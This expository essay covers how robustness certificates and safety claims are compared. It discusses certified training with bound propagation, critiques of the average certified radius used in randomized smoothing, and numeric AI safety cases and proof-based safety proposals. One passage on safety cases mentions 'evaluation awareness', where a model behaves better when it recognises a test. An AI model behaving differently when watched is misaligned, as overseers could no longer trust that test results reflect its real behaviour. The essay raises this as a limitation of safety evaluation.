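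This loss accumulates with depth. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, IBP multiplies the half-widths of their ranges by |W|, which is W without its minus signs, so positive and negative terms can't cancel. With 100 inputs per neuron and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, each layer makes the ranges ten times wider, and five layers make them 100,000 times wider (ignoring the step that sets negative values to zero).

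A tighter method, DeepZ, bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Here it uses a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and b ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding these cancels x₂, so a + b ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The score is then at least 0.5, so DeepZ certifies the picture. For this network and picture, the largest certified change is 0.875 under IBP and about 1.17 under DeepZ, while the largest safe change is 1.75.

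A *complete* verifier can find the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases according to which neurons are on. If both neurons are on, for example, a + b is 2x₁, which is at most 2. Two neurons give four cases, but 30 can give a billion, so the verifier often runs out of time.

Ordinary training doesn't keep the ranges narrow, so bound propagation can certify an ordinary network on almost no images at the usual perturbation sizes. Even networks that resist attacks well get few certificates. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained a network on attacked images of handwritten digits, which is called adversarial training. The network withstood a strong attack on 91.0% of the test images, but the best of five fast methods could certify only 11.9%.

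*Certified training* gets around this by including the bound in the training loss, so that the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all the recent leading methods.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

A certificate for an image proves that no allowed change can make the network misclassify it, while a successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Images with neither a certificate nor a successful attack are undecided.

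*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) measured both for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 2/255 of its full range. SABR and MTL-IBP are newer forms of certified training. SABR applies IBP only to a small region around an attacked image, and MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted sum of the loss under attack and the IBP loss. Neither computes a valid bound during training, but a separate verifier checks the finished network.

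| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The intervals for IBP and MTL-IBP don't overlap. On these test images, the MTL-IBP network is more robust by at least 8.3 points (64.41 − 56.10) and at most 11.7.

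The intervals for SABR's and MTL-IBP's true robust accuracy overlap. MTL-IBP has the higher certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 4.1 points above SABR's to 1.2 points below. Someone who follows the minimax-regret rule would choose MTL-IBP, but couldn't say that it is more robust.

The adversarially trained network is the hardest to rank. It has the lowest certified accuracy of the four networks but the highest accuracy under attack, so it may be the most robust or the least. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and certified none of the first ten. Choosing MTL-IBP over this network loses at most 8 points of robust accuracy, while choosing this network over MTL-IBP could lose nearly 68.

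At 2/255, the six certified training methods that Mao and colleagues tested rank in the same order by certified accuracy and by accuracy under attack. At 8/255, the order depends on the measure. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy (35.41%, against 35.34% for SABR), but SABR is slightly more accurate under attack, and the intervals for five of the six methods overlap.

### Changing the verifier

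A new verifier can reverse a ranking even if the networks stay the same. Jovanović and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with different bounding methods, then certified each network with every method. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. CROWN is similar to DeepZ and usually gives somewhat tighter bounds.

| Network trained with | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN | Accuracy under attack |
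|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% | 46.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepZ | 0.4% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| CROWN | 0% | 70.2% | 84.3% |

(The published table seems to have its CROWN and DeepZ headings swapped. These figures follow the paper's main results.)

The network trained with IBP has by far the highest certified accuracy when IBP is the verifier, but the lowest when CROWN is. Training fits the weights to one method of calculating bounds, and another method may give loose bounds on those weights even if it is tighter in general.

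Every certificate is valid no matter which verifier found it, so the fair comparison uses the best result for each network. The IBP network's true robust accuracy is then between 86.8% and 89.7%, and the CROWN network's is between 70.2% and 84.3%, so the IBP network is the more robust of the two. The DeepZ network's interval, 74.0% to 87.0%, slightly overlaps the IBP network's.

Time limits can matter too, though perhaps less than expected. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100. This reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208 and did not change how the methods compared.

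Verifiers can also be wrong. In the annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Rounding is a particular difficulty because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated input limits, so one tool could prove a network safe, another could "refute" the proof, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require counterexamples to stay exactly within the limits. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on how the computer rounds, so a lead of a few images is weak evidence that one method is better.

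### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In theory, training with a tighter method should give results at least as good as training with a looser one. A method that is always tighter certifies at least as many images on any network, including the network with the highest certified accuracy under the looser method. The best network for the tighter method therefore can't be worse. Jovanović and colleagues prove this, and then show that training with tighter methods tends to give worse results in practice.

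The next table gives their results for the same digits and the same 0.3 limit, with each method used for both training and certification. They measured tightness on an ordinary network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against perturbation size. The hybrid method hBox is provably tighter than IBP.

| Method | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Continuous? | Low sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
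| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| IBP for inner layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

They explain this *paradox of certified training* by the two properties in the last columns, which affect how easily training can find good weights.

A bound is discontinuous if it jumps when a weight changes slightly. For example, a network with one neuron might have the output y = 1 + max(0, x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the number that training adjusts. For any w from −1 to 1, the lowest possible output is 1, which is also the lower limit that IBP computes. CROWN computes its lower limit from one of two straight lines and switches between them at w = 0. At w = 0 the limit is 1, but at w = 0.01 it is 0.01. Training follows the slope of the loss, which does not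 indicate that such a jump is nearby.

Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights shift in a fixed direction, the IBP bound changes as a piecewise linear function. With DeepZ or CROWN, the bound is a ratio of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 for three layers of 100 neurons. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

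Jovanović and colleagues also tried modifying the methods to improve one property at a time, but this usually damaged another, and no modified version beat IBP. They couldn't measure how much each property contributes. The paradox also depends on perturbation size. With a different network design, DeepZ training did better than IBP at a limit of 0.1 (92.5% against 89.5%) and worse at 0.3 (64.2% against 74.0%).

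If an uneven loss is the cause, smoothing it should help. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens local dips. They certified all the networks with the same strong verifier, so the results don't depend on matching the verifier to the training. On a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, smoothing lowered certified accuracy from 37.7% to 34.1% for IBP training and raised it from 36.7% to 39.0% for CROWN training.

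This reversal is good evidence for the explanation, but tight methods are still not the best choice in general. At 8/255, IBP with ordinary training still beat CROWN with smoothing, by 25.7% to 22.2%. On a network with 1.25 million weights, CROWN with a form of smoothing that needs less compute beat MTL-IBP at 2/255, by 59.3% to 56.4%. But CROWN needed too much compute to train the standard network of about 17 million weights, on which MTL-IBP gets 64.4%.

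### Claimed gains after equal tuning

Papers that introduce a training method often compare its results with figures quoted from older papers, which may have used a weaker verifier or less tuning. Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in one program, fixed several errors in how earlier programs handled a common type of layer, and tuned every method systematically. Nearly all the methods improved, and the older ones often improved more.

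Each method has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered images against certified accuracy, so a paper can report a higher certified accuracy just by choosing a different trade-off. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials per method for each dataset and perturbation size, and kept the settings that no other trial beat on both measures.

The table shows, in percentage points, how MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed. The last column uses each method's highest certified accuracy among the settings that Kaulen and colleagues list for it. CROWN-IBP is an older method that combines the two kinds of bound.

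| MTL-IBP's lead over | Earlier papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, at 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.55 |
| CROWN-IBP, at 2/255 | 9.27 | 7.30 | 3.60 |
| IBP, at 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

At 2/255, most of MTL-IBP's lead over IBP is real, but more than half of its lead over CROWN-IBP came from poor tuning of the older method. At 8/255, MTL-IBP no longer leads IBP in certified accuracy. It still classifies more unaltered images correctly, by 3.2 points in the settings Kaulen and colleagues list, compared with 5.8 points in Mao and colleagues' results.

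Some methods cannot be ranked overall. At 2/255, one SABR network classifies 81.96% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 64.11%, while one MTL-IBP network classifies 79.87% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 64.54%. The better choice depends on how often the user expects attacks.

All these figures are probably too high for new photographs, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse on the test set.

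### What a buyer can infer

A buyer can conclude that one network is more robust than another on a set of test images if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack. Both figures have to refer to the same images and the same allowed changes. If a vendor gives only certified accuracies, the buyer can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the networks' robustness or from how easy the networks are to certify.

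The conclusion also doesn't carry over to other kinds of change. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. A certificate at 2/255 covers an attacker who changes all of them by 2/255, but not one who changes a single value by 3/255, even though the second change is 37 times smaller in straight-line distance. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that buyers who hear "guarantee" may neglect other protections, which would make certificates "security theater". They also point out that a certificate for a new image shows only that the answer is stable. If an attacker has already turned a stop sign into a "speed limit" sign, the certificate may be for the wrong answer. Attacked images may tend to have smaller certified radii, which could help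 a user rank images by risk, but no theorem supports this. In their view, a user can reliably act only on a missing certificate.

*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends such certificates because resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and because a proof ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks. That requirement is reasonable, but a network that meets it may still fail in other ways, and a higher certified accuracy doesn't make those failures less likely. When Mao and colleagues tested digit classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption, certified training helped with some and hurt with others, such as altered brightness. The classifiers' ranking by certified accuracy was not a good guide to their ranking on corrupted images.

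Certified training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network of the same design classifies 91.27% of them correctly, compared with 78.82% for the MTL-IBP network. If attackers alter fewer than about 15% of the images, the ordinary network makes fewer errors in total, even if every attack on it succeeds. A buyer might still prefer the certified network if errors that an attacker chooses do more harm than accidental ones.

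## Average certified radius in randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* needs only a network's outputs, whereas bound propagation has to follow every neuron, which makes it hard to use on large networks. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reports that smoothing scales better to large models and datasets than other certificates. Smoothing gives each image its own certified radius. For several years, researchers ranked training methods by the average of these radii, but this average can rank a useless classifier above a good one.

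### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that decides by vote. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) set out the standard way to certify the new classifier's predictions.

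1. The program makes 100 noisy copies and notes the most common answer.
2. It makes 100,000 new copies and counts how many get that answer.
3. From the count, it calculates a lower limit on p, the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, the program puts it in place of p in the formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where R is the certified radius and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. Otherwise it abstains.

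Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the answer "stop sign". The lower limit on p is 0.989, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.29 ≈ 0.57. This is a straight-line distance, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An attacker could change one value by 57% of its range, or 100 values by 5.7% each, and "stop sign" would still win the vote. (The guarantee covers the vote, so someone who uses the original network alone gets no protection from it.)

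The proof asks how much an attacker can change the vote by moving the image a distance d. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible network divides the space of images with a flat plane, and that even then the probability of the original answer is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This expression stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). If we know only p about the network, no proof can certify a larger radius. The expression has the same form as the limit on an attacker who sees a count with Gaussian noise, with d/σ in place of μ, and the first guarantees for randomized smoothing came from differential privacy.

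The radius also depends on the number of copies. If 99 of only 100 copies agree, the share is the same as before, but the lower limit on p drops to 0.911 and the radius to 0.34. Even if every copy agrees, the radius can't exceed 1.5σ with 100 copies or 3.8σ with 100,000. More noise raises this maximum but makes the images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got 67% of unaltered images right with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

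### From a curve to an average

A smoothed classifier's certified accuracy depends on the radius, so its results form a curve. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) observed that two classifiers are hard to compare unless one curve is above the other at every radius. They therefore also reported the *average certified radius* across test inputs, counting a wrong or uncertified answer as zero. The table compares their training method, MACER, with an earlier one, SmoothAdv, on CIFAR-10 photographs with σ = 0.5.

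| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 50% | 44% | 38% | 29% | 23% | 0.709 |
| MACER | 66% | 53% | 38% | 19% | 12% | 0.726 |

MACER has the larger average certified radius, but SmoothAdv certifies nearly twice as many images at a radius of 1.75. Zhai and colleagues noted that which method did better depended on the radius, but still concluded that MACER was more effective than previous methods.

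The average equals the area under the curve, so it weights every radius equally. This suits a user who expects attacks of every size, up to the largest radius anyone can certify, to be equally common, but most users probably care about a narrower range.

Average certified radius became the usual basis for claims of progress. Sun and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is the main critique of the measure, surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customized the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those relied on the average alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

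### How a constant answer can win

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that gives the same answer to every image can have an arbitrarily large average radius. Noise never changes its answer, so p is 1 for every image. On images where the answer is right, the certified radius grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases.

In their toy example, half the images belong to each of two classes and σ is 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right about half the images. The other is right about all of them, with p = 0.9 each time. The table gives their average radii. (Sun and colleagues report the first three rows, and the last follows from the same formula.)

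| Noisy copies per image | Constant answer | Right every time, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking flips between 50 and 100 copies and again between 100 and 200. After that, the constant classifier stays ahead because the other classifier's average cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28.

Every certificate behind these averages is valid at the stated confidence, and the constant classifier withstands every attack on the images it gets right. But the average does not measure which classifier is more robust, because a very large radius on one image can offset a wrong answer on another.

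The number of copies varies in practice because certification is slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) found that using 100 copies instead reduced the average radius on CIFAR-10 by more than half. Averages from papers that use different numbers of copies therefore aren't directly comparable.

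Using fewer noisy copies wouldn't change the ranking if it shrank every radius by the same proportion. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived an approximate rule for such proportional shrinkage. They tested it on a model that answers questions about images, adding noise to the image and using a second model to judge whether each reply was harmful. The average radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000, which matches the rule.

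But the rule assumes that p is not close to 1. In the toy example, going from 100,000 copies to 100 reduces the average by 40% for the classifier with p = 0.9 and by 61% for the constant one, which has p = 1. A network that has many images with p very close to 1 will therefore lose more from a small number of copies than a network with fewer such images.

### Why easy images dominate

The same problem affects ordinary networks, because the radius rises steeply as p approaches 1. With 100,000 copies and σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another image adds the same amount to the average, but it corrects the answer on 760 of every 1,000 noisy copies instead of 9.

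An image with p below 1/2 adds nothing to the average certified radius, so a training method doesn't improve the average by raising p from 0.1 to 0.4. Sun and colleagues found that newer methods left more images with p near 1 than plain training on noisy images did, but also more with p near 0. They warn that a face recognition system could have a high average and still never learn to recognize certain people.

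Some of these zeros arise because the standard formula assumes that all the votes against the leading answer could go to a single rival. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that a formula that also uses the runner-up's probability can certify images with p below 1/2. For example, if the right answer gets 40% of the votes and six others get 10% each, the standard formula gives no certificate, while the second formula gives a radius of about 0.51σ, before any allowance for sampling error. The standard average therefore underestimates what can be proved about some hard images, and may do so more for one network than another.

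### A record average from discarding images

To test whether focusing on easy images could explain the reported progress, Sun and colleagues made three changes to plain training on noisy images. Partway through, they discarded training images with p below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level. They then used images with a large radius more often, and searched for noise that would still fool the network on images it found easy. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1. CAT-RS had the highest average radius among the earlier methods they compared.

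| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with noise | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 0.534 |
| Discarding only | 46.8% | 37.6% | 28.7% | 20.2% | 7.4% | 0.665 |
| CAT-RS | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 24.9% | 14.2% | 0.815 |
| All three changes | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 25.6% | 16.1% | 0.844 |

With all three changes, the network set a record average certified radius after training that discarded 42% of the images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 9.5 percentage points lower than the plainly trained network's. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting step didn't set a record at any noise level, but it achieved 85–96% of the best earlier method's gain in average certified radius over plain training.

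This shows that a method can raise the average without being designed to do well on all images. The earlier gains may still be useful. In the table, the network with the record average certifies seven times as many images at a radius of 2.5 as the plainly trained one, which would matter to someone who expects large attacks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress.

Discarding hard images does not always hurt, either. With σ = 0.25, discarding alone raised certified accuracy from 66.7% to 69.3% at a radius of 0.25 and from 32.4% to 36.8% at 0.75, while accuracy at radius 0 fell by only 0.1 points. The average certified radius also rose, from 0.486 to 0.515. It was a fair summary in this case because the network improved at almost every radius.

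### Reporting the distribution of p

Sun and colleagues propose replacing the average with the distribution of p, measured with a large number of copies. For every threshold between 0.5 and 1, a paper would report the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with p above the threshold. One network is better than another, or dominates it, if its share is larger at every threshold. This removes the flips in the toy example, because the dominant network's expected certified accuracy is at least as high for any number of copies. Neither toy classifier dominates the other, because the constant one has a share of 50% at thresholds of both 0.8 and 0.95, while the other's share falls from 100% to zero.

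A user can also work out from the distribution what a network would achieve with fewer copies, without running it again. The network with the record average certifies 36.5% of images at a radius of 0.5 with 100,000 copies. With only 100 copies and 99% confidence, certifying that radius requires p to be at least 0.81, and 31.6% of the images meet this requirement.

The drawback is that many pairs of networks cannot be ranked. Of the seven networks that Sun and colleagues compared at σ = 0.5, the one with the highest average certifies the smallest share of images at thresholds below 0.75. Plain training is best up to about 0.65. Users have to decide which part of the range matters, a choice that was built into the average.

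Distributions of p are comparable only at the same noise level. A p of 0.9 means a radius of 0.32 when σ is 0.25 and 1.28 when σ is 1. To compare methods across noise levels, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy each method reaches at each radius, with σ chosen separately for each radius.

### Practice since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a defence of the average, and several newer papers compare certified accuracy at particular radii. Three of the four critics, Sun, Mao and Vechev, did so in their next paper on the subject, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). They use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image, and prove that the certificate remains valid as long as this choice stays the same everywhere within the radius.

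On CIFAR-10, their method certifies 45.3% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method that varies the noise. At radius 0 it trails, 70.5% to 76.5%. On ImageNet it leads at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 but trails at 2.0, 17.0% to 25.2%. In another experiment, the second network chooses between a specialist for small radii and one for large radii. The large-radius specialist is a network from the 2025 critique, which suits this role because it does very well on easy images, though poorly on hard ones.

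A classifier that always predicts the most common class can also score well on certified accuracy at a fixed radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this metric because it penalizes wrong answers and abstentions, so such a classifier can't score well unless its predictions are correct and certified. But they are correct and certified for every input in the most common class. If 90% of network traffic were harmless, the classifier could score 90% without ever detecting an intrusion. Reporting certified accuracy separately for each class would expose this.

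The average certified radius is also used to tune methods. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports accuracy at each radius, but selects each method's noise level by maximizing the area under the certified accuracy curve (or by minimizing the average error). That area equals the average radius, and maximizing it tends to favour heavy noise. If Sun and colleagues had applied this rule to their three CIFAR-10 networks, they would have picked the one with σ = 1, which fails on 58% of unaltered images, over the one with σ = 0.25, which fails on 23%.

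## Safety cases that put a number on risk or confidence

A certified radius comes with a proof, but nobody can yet prove that a large language model won't help someone carry out a disastrous cyberattack. A developer who wants to claim this has to argue for it in a safety case, and may put a number on the risk or on how much confidence the argument deserves. These numbers are even harder to compare than certified radii, because they depend on how much the developer tested and on assumptions about the world.

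### An argument from inability

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince a reviewer otherwise. A regulator or the company's board then uses the reviewed case to decide whether to go ahead.

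Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it is not good enough at hacking to do serious harm. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work with a published template for this argument. Its parts are:

- **Claim:** deploying the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
- **Argument:** the claim holds because the model would give no real help with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and poses no risk of new kinds of attack.
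- **Evidence:** this could include the model's scores on hacking exercises and reports from outside testers.
- **Confidence:** this is how strongly a reader should believe that the argument and evidence establish the claim.

The case also needs a scope, since people keep finding ways to improve a finished model. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

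Feakins and colleagues criticize the hacking template because it supports the claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument linking the two. Even if a model fails 50 hacking exercises, someone still has to explain why those exercises would have revealed an ability to invent a new attack.

They also object that AI developers tend to write safety cases after building the model and to rely on its test results. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not simply because it didn't crash during testing.

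### Tests without a failure

When a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the exact calculation described earlier for held-out test sets becomes simple. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the p at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no failures, is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Suppose two systems are equally safe, each failing on average once in 10,000 uses. One developer runs 1,000 tests and the other runs 3,000, and neither sees a failure. (The chances of this are 90% and 74%, respectively.) The 95% upper confidence limits on the failure rates are about 0.3% and 0.1%, so the second system looks three times safer, but only because its developer ran three times as many tests.

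A system with failures can even get a better limit than one without.

| Tests | Failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |

The developer who ran 3,000 tests can legitimately promise customers a limit of 0.1% rather than 0.3%, because the extra tests support the stronger promise. But it is a mistake to treat the two limits as a comparison of the systems.

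Running the same number of tests on both systems removes this bias, but if neither fails, they tie. To rank them, someone has to test them until they fail. If one fails once in 1,000 uses and the other once in 10,000, then 20,000 tests of each will typically produce about 20 failures in the first and 2 in the second. The 95% intervals for counts like these don't overlap.

Experience alone can't show that the risk of catastrophe is low enough. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets the limit at one in 10 million per year, and showing with 95% confidence that a model meets it would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. Running more copies of the model wouldn't reduce that time, because the limit applies to all the copies together.

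Littlewood and Strigini made this point about aircraft software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The usual target for the most critical flight systems was fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating that would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. They also showed that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a system and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours.

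They also considered other evidence, including good development practice, mathematical proofs about the program, and running several versions written by separate teams. They concluded that even all of these together could not justify a number so small. Separate teams, for example, tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so their programs don't fail independently.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the catastrophic risks of the company's Claude models, and lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a limit of 0.1% applies only to its behaviour in tests, and running more such tests wouldn't change that.

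### Confidence in seven steps

Tests alone can't show that a risk is very small, so a safety case has to rely on an argument. Barrett and colleagues asked how much confidence such an argument deserves. They distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence that the claim is true. For example, a developer would probably be more confident that the chance of damage above some amount is at most 1% than that a model poses no cyber risk at all, which is a stronger claim. If one developer reports 90% confidence and another 99%, that may be because they made different claims.

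Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the hacking case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and combined the confidence in them in two ways. If p₁ to p₇ are the probabilities that the components hold, the *product* method gives

p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇,

and the *sum of doubts* method gives

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)].

The product is right if the components are independent. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit on the probability that all seven hold, however they are related, as long as the seven probabilities are correct. The table shows the results when confidence is the same in every component.

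| Confidence in each component | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 32% | below zero |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

With 85% confidence in each of the seven components, the doubts add up to 105%, so their sum gives no useful lower bound on overall confidence. To reach 95% overall, Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% confidence in every component under either method. They doubt that anyone could be so sure of judgments about uncertain future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. To reach 95% with 100 components, the doubt about each could average only 0.05%.

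Even 95% confidence in a safety argument would be far too low for the worst harms. Suppose the claimed yearly risk is below one in 10 million, but the risk is one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. A 5% chance that the argument is wrong then contributes a yearly risk of one in 20,000, which is 500 times the claimed limit.

Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on the structure of the argument. A developer could reach higher confidence in a claim by making several separate arguments for it. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if both assume that the tests brought out the model's full ability, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, the doubt can't fall below 5%.

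The probabilities in a safety case can come from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of the experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce and the reasoning easier to inspect. This helps reviewers, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and language models trained on similar text may well share blind spots.

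They found the process of estimating more useful than the totals, because a developer can use it to see which doubts matter most. Suppose the doubt is 1% about each of six components and 10% about a seventh. Subtracting the sum of these doubts from 100% gives an overall confidence of 84%. Resolving the largest doubt raises it to 94%, while resolving any other raises it only to 85%. If every doubt is really three times as large, the overall confidence should be 52%, not 84%, but the seventh component is still the weakest.

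This ranking fails if the errors are uneven, for example if a doubt that the developer put at 1% is really 20%. Developers are likely to miss this kind of error in their own work, which supports Barrett and colleagues' advice to have outsiders attack the argument. Barrett and colleagues also consider how likely a doubt is to prove justified, whether it would break the logic of the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. If the 10% doubt takes a year to settle and the others a week each, it makes sense to start with the smaller ones.

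### Proposals for proved limits on harm

Some researchers would rather replace the argument with a proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a design with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

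For example, an AI might control an insulin pump. The world model describes how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification requires blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level. The verifier might prove that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million per day. But if one patient in 1,000 takes a drug that changes the response to insulin, and the world model omits this, the proof doesn't cover those patients. For a randomly chosen patient, the upper bound on the risk is then only about one in 1,000 per day.

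In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson mainly objects that formal safety proofs are about a model of the world and not the world itself. He considers the threats that worry people most, such as engineered pandemics, far too complex to model well enough for a strong guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to include uncertainty and to be deliberately cautious, so it doesn't have to predict everything. For example, it could allow for a wider range of responses to insulin than any real patient has, which would loosen the limit but keep it valid. This is a good reply for an insulin pump, because doctors can measure how patients respond. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant with millions of users, because nobody knows how wide the range would have to be.

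In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues deal with uncertainty about the world model itself. Their program keeps a list of theories about the world, gives each a starting probability, and updates it as data come in. Before the AI acts, it calculates an upper limit on the chance that the action causes harm, and blocks the action if that limit is too high.

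One of their results concerns the true theory, τ*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the data never push its probability too low:

P(τ* | data) ≥ δ · P(τ*).

Any theory whose probability has fallen below a cut-off can be ignored, so the chance of harm is at most the highest value that any remaining theory gives. If the true theory had a starting probability of at least 10% and δ is 5%, the cut-off is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%.

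| Theory | Probability after the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The limit is 50% because theory C is still above the cut-off, even though the average over the three theories is only 0.7%. If more data push theory C below 0.5%, the limit drops to 1%.

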